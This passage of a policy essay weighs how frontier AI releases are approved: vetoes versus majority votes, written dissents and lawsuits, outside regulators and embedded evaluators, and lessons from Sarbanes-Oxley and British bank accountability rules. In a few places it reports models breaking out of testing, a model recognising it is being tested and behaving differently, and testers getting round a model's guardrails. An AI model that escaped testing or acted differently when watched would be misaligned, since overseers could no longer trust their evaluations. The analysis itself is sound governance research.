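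Even so, the guidelines combine a written dissent, a named person who answers for the outcome, and vetoes. OpenAI assigns somebody to write the dissent, whereas the people on a signatory's list write what they believe. An assigned critic guarantees an objection, but readers may come to treat it as an exercise.

There may also be fewer real vetoes than there appear to be. Research heads and vice-presidents can review safety cases, and IT之家 describes these same leaders as answering for the runs. If one person does both jobs for the same run, their veto adds almost nothing, since nobody needs a veto over their own proposal.

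### Four groups that all have to agree

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, wanted vetoes to cover releases as well. His *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* examined the first version of the framework, from December 2023, which gave roles to the preparedness team, the Safety Advisory Group, leadership and the board. He was glad that the board could reverse a decision without dismissing the chief executive, but worried that nobody earlier in the process could block it.

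He proposed requiring all four groups to sign off on any potentially risky release and on any decision to continue development past a checkpoint. He expected them to use this power sparingly, leaving reasonable decisions to leadership and sometimes disagreeing without vetoing. Each group would also have a "big red button" to halt things immediately in an emergency, until people had time to think.

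His example was the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched in 1986 despite warnings from engineers who could advise but not veto. More recently, two OpenAI employees warned executives about weak security months before the company's models broke out of testing, and the executives ignored them, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a *New York Times* report carried in The Straits Times. With a veto, either employee could have held up the tests. But a company that gave every worried employee a veto would release very little, so it matters how many people hold one and how often they are wrong.

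### Why vetoes and votes make different mistakes

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the basic trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) by comparing two ways of organising people who screen projects and sometimes misjudge them. In what they called a hierarchy, such as a panel of reviewers who each hold a veto, a project goes ahead only if everyone approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, even if other screeners reject the project. If each screener independently approves a certain project with probability *p*, two screeners approve it with probability *p*² in a hierarchy and 2*p* − *p*² in a polyarchy. The hierarchy therefore lets through fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones. Which system is better depends on how common bad projects are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

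One argument for voting is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785. If an odd number of voters each have the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and their errors are independent, then a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter. The majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. But if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, larger groups do worse.

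Suppose each reviewer catches an unsafe model 70% of the time and wrongly blocks a safe one 10% of the time. Three reviewers with vetoes miss an unsafe model only if all of them miss it, which happens 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. But a safe model has to get past all three, which happens only 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time, so the vetoes block 27.1% of safe models.

Under majority rule, two reviewers have to object. All three catch an unsafe model 34.3% of the time and exactly two catch it 44.1% of the time, so the majority stops 78.4% of unsafe models. The same calculation for safe models gives 2.8%. If one model in 20 is unsafe, 1,000 models contain 50 unsafe ones and 950 safe ones, with these results:

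| Who decides | Unsafe models stopped | Safe models blocked | Missed hazards per 1,000 models | False blocks per 1,000 models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 70% | 10% | 15 | 95 |
| Three reviewers with vetoes | 97.3% | 27.1% | 1.35 | 257.45 |
| A majority of three | 78.4% | 2.8% | 10.8 | 26.6 |

The majority makes fewer errors of both kinds than the single reviewer, as Condorcet's theorem predicts. The vetoes stop far more unsafe models, but also far more safe ones. Two vetoes, which is probably how Anthropic's joint approval works, would fall in between, stopping 91% of unsafe models and 19% of safe ones.

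Compared with a majority vote, three vetoes avoid 9.45 missed hazards but add 230.85 false blocks, so they are the better rule only if one missed hazard does more harm than about 24 false blocks.

The two rules give different results only when exactly one reviewer objects. On these numbers, a model with one objector has about a 4% chance of being unsafe, slightly below the initial 5%, because two approvals outweigh one objection. The choice between vetoes and a majority therefore depends on whether a company should hold back a model with about a 4% chance of being unsafe.

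For the worst hazards, holding back a release may well be right. Suppose a false block costs $500 million in lost sales and customer benefits while the company runs more tests. Vetoes are then worthwhile if a missed hazard costs more than about $12 billion on average. A disaster on the scale that OpenAI calls severe harm could easily cost more than that, but an unsafe model does not always cause a disaster. If one in ten missed hazards led to $200 billion in damage, the average cost would be $20 billion and vetoes would be better, but if only one in 20 did, the average would be $10 billion and a majority vote would be better.

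The threshold also depends heavily on how many models are unsafe. If one in 100 is unsafe, vetoes are worthwhile only when missing a hazard is at least about 127 times as bad as blocking a safe model. If one in five is unsafe, that figure falls to about five.

Vetoes make most sense where a mistaken block does little harm or where the harm from a missed hazard can't be undone. Mowshowitz's emergency button fits well, since a mistaken two-day halt does little harm. Under OpenAI's training guidelines, according to Bu, a run pauses in a similar way without any veto if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. Publishing a model's weights is also a good candidate for vetoes because it is irreversible. The case is weaker for a model that customers use through the company's own servers.

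### Would careful votes do the same job?

Mowshowitz's veto holders would sometimes disagree without vetoing, which changes the numbers. Suppose the same reviewers veto only when they have serious doubts, so that each now catches only 50% of unsafe models. If their errors follow a bell curve, each would block about 3.5% of safe models. Three such reviewers, each with a veto, would stop 87.5% of unsafe models and about 10% of safe ones. A single ordinary reviewer blocks as many safe models but misses far more unsafe ones.

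But the company can also tell voters to object more readily. If each then catches 80% of unsafe models and blocks about 17% of safe ones, a majority of three stops 89.6% of unsafe models and about 7.5% of safe ones, which is better than the restrained vetoes on both counts. When all reviewers judge the same question with equal skill, a company that wants more caution should probably keep the vote and ask them to object more readily.

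Release reviewers rarely have the same skill, though. The head of biological testing may be the only one who can recognise a biological hazard. Suppose this specialist catches 70% of such hazards, while the other two reviewers cannot recognise them and object 10% of the time whether or not the model is hazardous. A majority vote then stops only 13.6% of models with a biological hazard, because the other two usually outvote the specialist. If each reviewer has a veto, the company stops 75.7%.

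The best reason to prefer vetoes to a vote is that the jury theorem assumes each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and on a specialised hazard most voters may not be. A company could limit each veto to its holder's own subject, so that the head of cybersecurity testing could not block a model over biology. This limit would also make it easier to check whether the holder had used the veto well.

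Competition gives a further argument for vetoes. Suppose five companies each build a model with the same hazard. The hazard reaches the public if any one of them releases its model, so the industry is a polyarchy even if each company is a hierarchy. If errors are independent, all five companies hold their models back only 17% of the time with a single decider each, 30% with a majority vote of three reviewers, and 87% when each of three reviewers has a veto. If only one company adopts vetoes and the other four keep single deciders, all five hold back 23% of the time. A company that adopts vetoes alone therefore accepts all the extra false blocks but gets little of this protection.

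### When everyone reads the same test results

All these gains depend on the reviewers making their mistakes independently. If all three rely on one flawed report and draw the same conclusion from it, they are no better than a single reviewer, and every design stops 70% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones.

Reality probably lies between these extremes, but even a partial overlap weakens the case for vetoes. Suppose the company's tests reveal nothing wrong with one unsafe model in five, so no reviewer can catch it, and each reviewer catches 87.5% of the rest, which keeps each reviewer's overall rate at 70%. Three vetoes now stop 79.8% of unsafe models and a majority vote stops 76.6%, so the vetoes' advantage has shrunk to about three percentage points. If vetoes still block 27.1% of safe models and the majority blocks 2.8%, missing a hazard has to be about 140 times as bad as a false block,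 rather than 24 times, before vetoes are the better rule.

Reviewers of a frontier model may all make the same mistake for several reasons. The model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, in which case all the reviewers would see the same reassuring behaviour. OpenAI's guidelines call for staff to track this. IT之家 reports that OpenAI also wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including its use to generate data or grade results. If such a model had helped to grade another, its errors could reach every reviewer through the scores. Mowshowitz says that no small team, however skilled, can draw out everything a model can do the way the whole internet will after release.

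If everyone with a veto over training had shared the mistaken estimate that left the Hugging Face model unmonitored, their vetoes would have made no difference. A second team that tests the model separately, with its own methods, would help more than a fourth veto. The dissent report in OpenAI's guidelines may also help if its writer can run new tests instead of only rereading the training team's results.

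### Pressure on the person who says no

A recorded dissent only requires the company to reply in writing, but a veto can stop a launch, and everyone waiting for that launch will know who is holding it up. The chief executive may call, colleagues may point out that two other experts were satisfied, and the person may start to doubt a sound objection. People who are afraid to speak are unlikely to use a veto, and three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, one of whom had helped lead the company's safety cases programme, wrote this in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which they addressed to the bodies that oversee safety there.

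If a sole objector always gives in, three vetoes work like a majority vote, because a release then stops only when at least two people object. If a sole objector gives in half the time, the company stops about 88% of unsafe models and 15% of safe ones. Pressure on sole objectors therefore moves the results towards those of a majority vote, even though nobody chose that rule.

Veto holders can also bargain. A head of safeguards might approve a doubtful model in return for 20 more staff, or two reviewers might review each other's projects leniently. Some of these deals could make the company safer. But whoever makes such a deal signs an approval, so the board sees three approvals and no sign that anyone was worried. Someone who can only dissent has less to trade, because the release can go ahead anyway, so they are more likely to leave their objection in the file.

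Hamilton's complaint that shared decisions hide blame applies more to votes than to vetoes. After a unanimous vote of three, each member can truthfully say the release would have gone ahead without their support. After a split vote, the member who voted against it can blame the other two. A veto holder has neither excuse, since they could have stopped the release alone. Still, three veto holders who approve a disastrous release can each say they trusted the others' expertise. OpenAI's guidelines deal with this by making the leader of the training run accountable, whoever else approved.

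Reviewers may also read less carefully when they know that others will check, which is a greater concern with a majority vote than with vetoes. If one careful reviewer catches 70% of unsafe models, three reviewers with vetoes would catch more than that as a group unless each one's rate fell to about 33%. With a majority vote, the group would lose its advantage once each one's rate fell to about 64%.

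### A signatory who counts the objections

A single signatory can consult advisers before deciding, unlike the decider in the table's first row. If three advisers each give an independent opinion and the signatory always follows the majority, the company stops 78.4% of unsafe models and blocks 2.8% of safe ones, the same as if the advisers had voted. If the signatory stops a release whenever any adviser objects, the results are the same as with three vetoes. The signatory can also vary the rule, for example by letting one objection stop the release of a model's weights but requiring two to stop the release of a model that stays on the company's own servers. They can give a specialist's warning more weight than two approvals from people who know little about the subject.

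A company could write some of this into a fixed rule, for example by giving specialists vetoes over open releases and putting other releases to a vote. But the signatory can count the objections and also read the reasons for them, which no fixed rule can do. If three opinions agree, the signatory might notice that they all cite the same test.

This answer works only if the signatory usually follows the advisers' majority. Suppose the signatory launches despite a majority objection half the time, equally often for safe and unsafe models. The company then stops only 39.2% of unsafe models, compared with 70% for the single reviewer in the table. To match that 70%, the signatory can override no more than about one in nine majority objections.

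Some overrides will be right, because the signatory may know something the advisers do not. Others will happen because the launch date is close. The written replies help a board tell these apart, but the board reads them only after the signatory has signed. A veto blocks the release unless its holder gives way.

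## The case for confidential objections, and the case for deciding outside the company

The six rules depend on reviewers writing down what they really think and on a company being fit to judge its own model. Corporate lawyers have good reasons to doubt that people are candid in writing, and many people who want governments to regulate AI, including Anthropic's chief executive, think a company shouldn't have the last word on its own releases.

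### What a dissent can prove in court

In a US civil lawsuit, each side can use a process called discovery to make the other hand over documents that bear on the case, provided the burden is proportionate. Marking a document "confidential" doesn't exempt it. A judge can limit who reads it before trial, but documents shown to a jury usually become public.

Suppose criminals had used Tern, a fictional model from Halden, to break into a hospital. The hospital could sue Halden, and the hospital's lawyers would ask for the release file. They would find a dissent that put the chance of such a break-in at 20%, and a signed reply that the release would be worth making even at 20%.

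The dissent would hurt Halden even if its reasoning was poor, because it shows that the chief executive knew about the danger before the release. In California, a jury can add punitive damages to ordinary compensation if a company consciously disregarded other people's safety and an officer, director or senior manager knew of the danger. Plaintiffs often struggle to prove that a warning from the laboratory reached senior management, but here the signatory's reply proves it. A California appeals court relied on similar evidence in 1981, when it upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford after a Pinto caught fire in a collision. Ford's crash tests had revealed the danger, and the jury heard evidence that managers put off cheap design changes to save money.

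Companies sometimes try to protect a document by copying in a lawyer. Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, but only if they were made to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what ordinary employees tell the company's lawyers, but that it does not protect the underlying facts. A reviewer who tells the company's lawyer that Tern can break into networks must still answer truthfully when the hospital's lawyer asks whether it can. Since reviewers write dissents to help the signatory decide on a release, copying in a lawyer would probably not make them privileged.

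Halden could instead send reviewers to its lawyers, who would advise the signatory. Privilege might well cover those conversations, but it would belong to the company. The reviewer couldn't publish the objection, and the board might see only a lawyer's summary of it.

### How people write when a court may read it

A cautious lawyer will therefore tell reviewers to raise objections by phone rather than in writing. Reviewers who still write will soften their objections, so that "this will get people hurt" becomes "some questions remain open". Central banks' experience suggests that people speak differently when they expect their words to be published, and safety staff who fear for their jobs have another reason to be vague.

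Other reviewers will object too much, because staying silent before a disaster could end a career, while a needless dissent takes an afternoon. If silence before a disaster would hurt a reviewer 100 times as much as a needless dissent, the reviewer is better off objecting whenever the chance of disaster is above about 1%. The signatory then learns very little from an objection. If one model in 20 is unsafe, and a reviewer objects to 70% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, an objection raises the chance that the model is unsafe from 5% to about 27%. If the reviewer objects to every unsafe model and 90% of safe ones, an objection raises it only to about 5.5%.

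A dissent could also leak, and a rival or a politician could quote its most alarming sentence and leave out the reply. If the dissent explains how testers got past the safeguards, it could help an attacker. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this kind of risk as one reason for keeping some safety information from the public.

People who hold this view still want objections to reach the board, but through a trusted intermediary who passes on the reviewer's concern without naming them. US pilots have had a similar system since 1976. They report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons. The FAA has bound itself not to use these reports to punish pilots, except when they involve accidents or crimes.

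Removing names from reports works for pilots because thousands of them could have written any given one. Halden has five reviewers, and only one runs cybersecurity testing, so everyone would know who wrote a dissent about break-ins even with the name removed.

### What silence costs

Keeping objections out of writing also protects a company less than it might expect. The hospital's lawyers can question employees under oath, and a reviewer who warned the chief executive over lunch has to say so. Halden then has to respond to a warning that people remember differently, and it has no dated record of its reply.

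Courts don't normally punish a company for never having written something down, but a company that can reasonably expect a lawsuit must keep the relevant records it has. Google let employees' chats be deleted automatically while it was under that duty. In 2023, a federal judge told the jury in Epic Games' antitrust case, which Google lost, that it could infer the missing chats would have hurt Google.

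Directors run a different risk, because Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, requires them to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's most serious dangers. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, shareholders sued Boeing's directors. In 2021 a Delaware judge let the case proceed, largely because the board's records showed so little sign that it had monitored aircraft safety. The case settled for $237.5 million.

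A file of written dissents can even be the company's best defence. Negligence depends on whether the company took reasonable care, and Halden can show that it added identity checks because a reviewer objected. The legal argument against written dissents is therefore weaker for the company than it first looks. It remains strong as a prediction of how individual reviewers will behave, because they may have to testify and don't benefit from the company's defence.

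Congress could change that by law, as it did for hospitals in 2005. Patients who sue generally cannot get the analyses of medical errors that staff send to a registered patient safety organisation, although they can still get their medical records. A similar law could let regulators read dissents over AI releases but keep them out of damages suits. Reviewers would write more freely, but injured people would lose some of their best evidence.

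### Who reads the file, and when

Without a new law, the company can still share the file in stages. The board gets everything at signing, a regulator gets it on request, and the public gets a version perhaps a year after the model's release, without the details that would help an attacker. A court can order the company to hand over the file at any stage, so staging protects against leaks and headlines better than against lawsuits. Showing a regulator a privileged memo also usually ends the privilege, so legal advice belongs in a separate folder.

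Anthropic (2026) has proposed redaction rules that would suit the public version. Its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of recommendations to governments from June, would let developers redact trade secrets and anything that would compromise public safety, model security or national security. Developers could redact only what is necessary and would have to describe the nature of each redaction.

Such rules can hide important evidence, as Anthropic's own practice shows. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on what was removed.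 It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Dissents need at least that much protection. If the public learns that two of five reviewers objected and that the company has redacted one of the reasons, journalists and legislators know what to ask about. Someone other than the signatory should choose the redactions, since the signatory has the most to gain from hiding the reasons for an objection.

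There can also be a good reason to delay publication. OpenAI wants outside assessors to allow time for fixes before they publish their findings, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That makes sense for a security hole, but less sense for an objection that the whole release was a mistake, which the company can't patch.

### Why a company might be the wrong judge

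Even if the file is candid, the company still makes the decision, and it doesn't bear all the consequences. Suppose a delay would cost a company $500 million, while a disaster would do $200 billion of damage, of which the company would bear $20 billion through lawsuits and lost business. The delay is worthwhile for society if it reduces the risk of disaster by more than 0.25 percentage points, but for the company only if it reduces the risk by more than 2.5 points. A signatory could read every dissent, agree with all the forecasts, serve the shareholders honestly, and still release a model when the reduction falls between those two figures. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public's interests, but the company would still not have to pay for the other $180 billion.

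Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts more weight on competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends on developers' choices, including whether they are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong. He also writes in the essay that letting big technology companies regulate themselves cannot be "a complete solution", as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Some developers may choose badly, and a single careless company can endanger the public even if the others behave safely.

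Critics apply the argument to Amodei too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives could start a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Companies sometimes restrain themselves. Stanton reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. But the executives who chose that delay could have chosen otherwise, and outsiders had no say in the decision.

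### Proposals for an outside decision

Amodei's November outline would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or starts using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The government could block commercial release, internal training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for these decisions, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The outline's other proposals are evaluators inside each company, a limit on AI improving itself without human involvement, and some control over the pace of the whole industry.

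This goes further than Anthropic's June framework. Amodei had already written that month that governments should block or reverse unsafe releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But the framework set out several options for blocking. Under one of them, an agency could act only if the developer skipped a required report or evaluation, used an evaluator who was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, gave the evaluator too little time or access, or deployed a model that the developer or the evaluator had found to pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency couldn't act on its own view of the risk, and might have to go to court for a remedy. Much of this would happen after a release. The usual penalties would be fines and a ban on deploying further models, with limits on existing models only in extreme cases.

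*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), from the think tank Third Way, proposes that every frontier model face an independent review before launch, and that a model which fails should stay off the market. Decisions would be temporary and reversible where possible, and trusted defenders of critical infrastructure could get a model first.

Sexton considers two kinds of reviewer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models, could use classified intelligence, but it sits within the Commerce Department, where a president could interfere. Its $15 million budget is also far too small, and Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. Government-licensed private auditors might be harder for the White House to control, but the AI companies would pay them. Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have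 to report it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the model. Sexton objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before launch, whether to block a model.

Companies have helped to write the competing plans, so they may end up with a regulator that suits them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a frontier developer's blueprint, which would strengthen CAISI and turn several state AI laws into federal law, but would then override the states. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes something at least as strong as the company's own framework.

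### What the US government can see and stop now

No US law yet requires a company to get approval before it releases a frontier model. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and said it did not create a licensing requirement (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). One of the order's goals is to reduce burdensome regulation, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step, according to Fortune (2026). In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not release details of how the arrangement works.

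Ten days after the order, the government stopped a model anyway, using export controls that effectively suspended worldwide access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Sexton reports that another company had found a way around the model's guardrails and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. It treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable, very differently. Sexton concludes that the government already has a veto over releases, and that the task is to tie that veto to evidence and rules.

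On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of these. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Under the accord, outsiders would check the controls, but the company would still make the release decision.

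### Outside evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months, with access to some of what its employees see. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and wanted them to verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

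Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access" in October. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised the same in September, but OpenAI's November pilot is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but wrote that the pilot did not meet Altman's promise.

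The limits on outside evaluators matter if they are to receive confidential objections. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least judge how much its conclusions cover.

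Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks that the comparison with bank supervisors fails. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The lack of independent authority seems decisive for release decisions, because evaluators who depend on the company's permission can usefully embarrass it but can't stop a launch.

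### When approval becomes a rubber stamp

Giving outsiders the power to block a release would answer Gyges, but their approval might still mean little. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to requiring a company to halt development unless it can convince outside auditors that its model is safe. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while under heavy pressure to let AI progress continue. Companies would probably carry on much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

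Anthropic's framework suggests partial remedies for weak auditors, including pooled funding, so that evaluators don't depend on one customer, and random assignment of highly rated evaluators, so that companies can't choose a lenient one. These would help with auditors who are beholden to the companies they assess, but not with an honest auditor who has no reliable way to judge the argument.

But the same ignorance is a reason not to rely on a signatory. If outside experts can't tell whether a model is safe, a chief executive can't either, and has more incentive to conclude that it is. Westover's argument favours rules that don't depend on anyone's judgement of a particular model, such as a six-month wait before a company may use a new model for AI research, or a cap on the computing power it uses for that research. Officials don't need to assess a safety case to check that a company has waited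 six months. These rules also slow down safe work, and someone must still decide whether customers should get the model.

### A regulator still needs someone to question

A release can require both a signatory and outside approval. The signatory decides whether the company will apply to release the model, and the regulator decides whether to allow it, so either can stop the release. The signatory should sign first, because a chief executive who signs after the government has approved can blame the government, as New York's governor blamed his council.

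The design would give a regulator a person who has to explain the decision and a guide to the evidence. Anthropic's framework would penalise companies for misleading statements about their safety tests, and investigators will find it easier to establish what a company knew if one executive read the evidence and signed. CAISI could not repeat every test within 30 days on its present budget, but it could start with the points on which Halden's own experts disagreed. It would also have the dissenters' names and could interview them without the chief executive in the room.

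This would put more pressure on the people who object, because a dissent that might persuade a regulator to block a launch is close to a veto. A regulator could ease the pressure by questioning all five reviewers about every release, whether or not they objected, so that a blocked launch would not reveal who had dissented.

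## Does signing in person make people more careful?

Much of the case for a signatory depends on whether signing changes how that person behaves. Supporters expect someone who signs alone, and may have to defend the decision later, to read the evidence more closely than a committee member would. Finance is a good place to check this because legislators and regulators have several times required an individual's name on work that an organisation used to approve. Each requirement took effect on a fixed date, so researchers can compare behaviour before and after.

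### Executives who certify their accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 makes a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer certify every annual and quarterly report. They state that they have read it, that to their knowledge it contains no important falsehood or misleading omission, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls, the checks that catch errors and theft. They confirm that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls and any fraud by managers. Section 906 adds a shorter certification. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report under it faces up to $1 million in fines and ten years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if the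 false certification is wilful.

Most of these statements concern facts that already exist when the executive signs. A release signatory makes a judgment about the future, which a prosecutor would struggle to prove false. The closest equivalent would be for the signatory to certify the file, stating that they have read every dissent and know of no relevant test result missing from it.

No chief executive can personally check the accounts of 60 subsidiaries, so many companies introduced sub-certifications, which the Act does not require. Division heads and finance managers sign similar statements about their own figures and send them upwards. A manager who knows a figure is wrong then has to speak up or put a lie in writing. But the chief executive can also use these managers' signatures as an excuse.

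An early prosecution showed that pressure can overcome a reluctance to sign. HealthSouth, a hospital company, had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Its finance chief, Weston Smith, testified that he at first refused to certify the accounts in August 2002, but signed after the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, persuaded him. Smith pleaded guilty. Scrushy said his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him of every charge.

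Researchers first looked for an effect in share prices. In June 2002, shortly before the Act, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 688 large firms to certify their earnings figures by 14 August. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no significant share-price reaction for firms that certified or for those that missed the deadline. Haslem told Florida State University (2007) that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad". But *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2006), which covered the same order, found that certifying firms' shares rose, on average, by more than market movements would explain.

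Neither result settles whether executives took more care. Share prices move when investors learn something unexpected, and investors expected most of these firms to certify. Also, the order applied to reports firms had already filed, so extra care could only lead to corrections.

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) came closer to measuring behaviour in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*. Managers who want to reach a profit target can adjust accounting estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, or change the business itself, for example by cutting research. After the Act, managers adjusted estimates less and changed the business more. The Act also created a new audit regulator and required audits of internal controls, so the shift can't be attributed to the signatures alone. It is still a warning for AI companies, because an executive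 who has to sign for a release may take more risks at stages that need no signature, such as letting staff use an unreleased model.

Britain considered copying the American rule. Brydon (2019), in *Independent Review into the Quality and Effectiveness of Audit*, recommended that the government consider a signed statement on internal controls from the chief executive and finance chief. The version Britain eventually adopted, for financial years starting in 2026, is a declaration by the whole board.

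### Named responsibility in British banks

In 2013, a UK parliamentary commission on banking concluded that top bankers had escaped accountability for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, was designed to remove both excuses. Each senior manager has a statement of the parts of the business they are responsible for, and the firm keeps a map of all these responsibilities to show that there are no gaps. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible for that area, but it must prove that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that job. Parliament originally put the burden of proof on managers, but dropped that requirement before it took effect.

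The regime makes a manager responsible for an area all year round, so the manager's role is closer to that of aviation's accountable executive than to that of someone who signs one release. The manager is also judged on how they acted rather than on how things turned out.

Few managers have faced penalties. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a colleague. The case that most resembles a bad release decision involved another bank, TSB, which moved its customers to a new computer platform in April 2018. Many couldn't use their accounts properly, and the bank didn't return to normal until December. Five years after the move, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620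 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the company running the platform was ready. TSB itself paid a £48.65 million fine and £32.7 million in compensation, which together were about a thousand times his fine.

Few penalties could mean that managers are behaving well or that regulators rarely catch them, and the official evaluation doesn't show which. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), the PRA concluded that senior people were taking more responsibility for their actions and had become easier to hold to account. In *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, Reid reports that around 95% of the 120 firms surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour. But those firms were fewer than a tenth of the roughly 1,500 that the PRA regulated, they were answering their own regulator, and the PRA had no comparable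 group of firms outside the regime. Reid's interviewees would discuss the regime only anonymously.

According to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020), the PRA sees the regime mainly as a tool for supervision and acknowledges that enforcement cases take a long time. A supervisor with a statement of responsibilities knows whom to call about a problem, which is useful even if no fine follows.

The government is now cutting the regime back. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime Consultation Response* (2026) sets a target of halving the regime's burden on firms while keeping individual accountability. The main cuts are to the tier below senior managers, in which firms must certify every year that staff who could do significant harm are fit for their jobs. Large firms said this meant thousands of assessments a year, and several respondents said the certificate had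 become a formality. A small minority thought the certificates reinforced a culture of accountability below senior management. Most of the complaints came from the industry that pays for the certificates, so they are weak evidence that the certificates achieved nothing.

On 22 October the regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct, estimated that the proposals would save firms £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). Firms could fill some senior roles by notifying the regulator, without waiting for approval. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warned about who this could let in. The government also plans to remove the detailed rules on statements of responsibilities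 from legislation, although regulators could keep them in their own rulebooks. These legal changes depend on the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which was still a bill in November (Salem and Borley, 2026, *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA*).

After ten years, the government still wants a few named senior people to be accountable but no longer thinks mass certification is worth the cost. An AI company should probably keep its list of people entitled to object short. It should also ask anyone who signs a statement of no objection to write down what they checked, because signing alone can quickly become routine.

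### Auditors who sign and auditors who are only named

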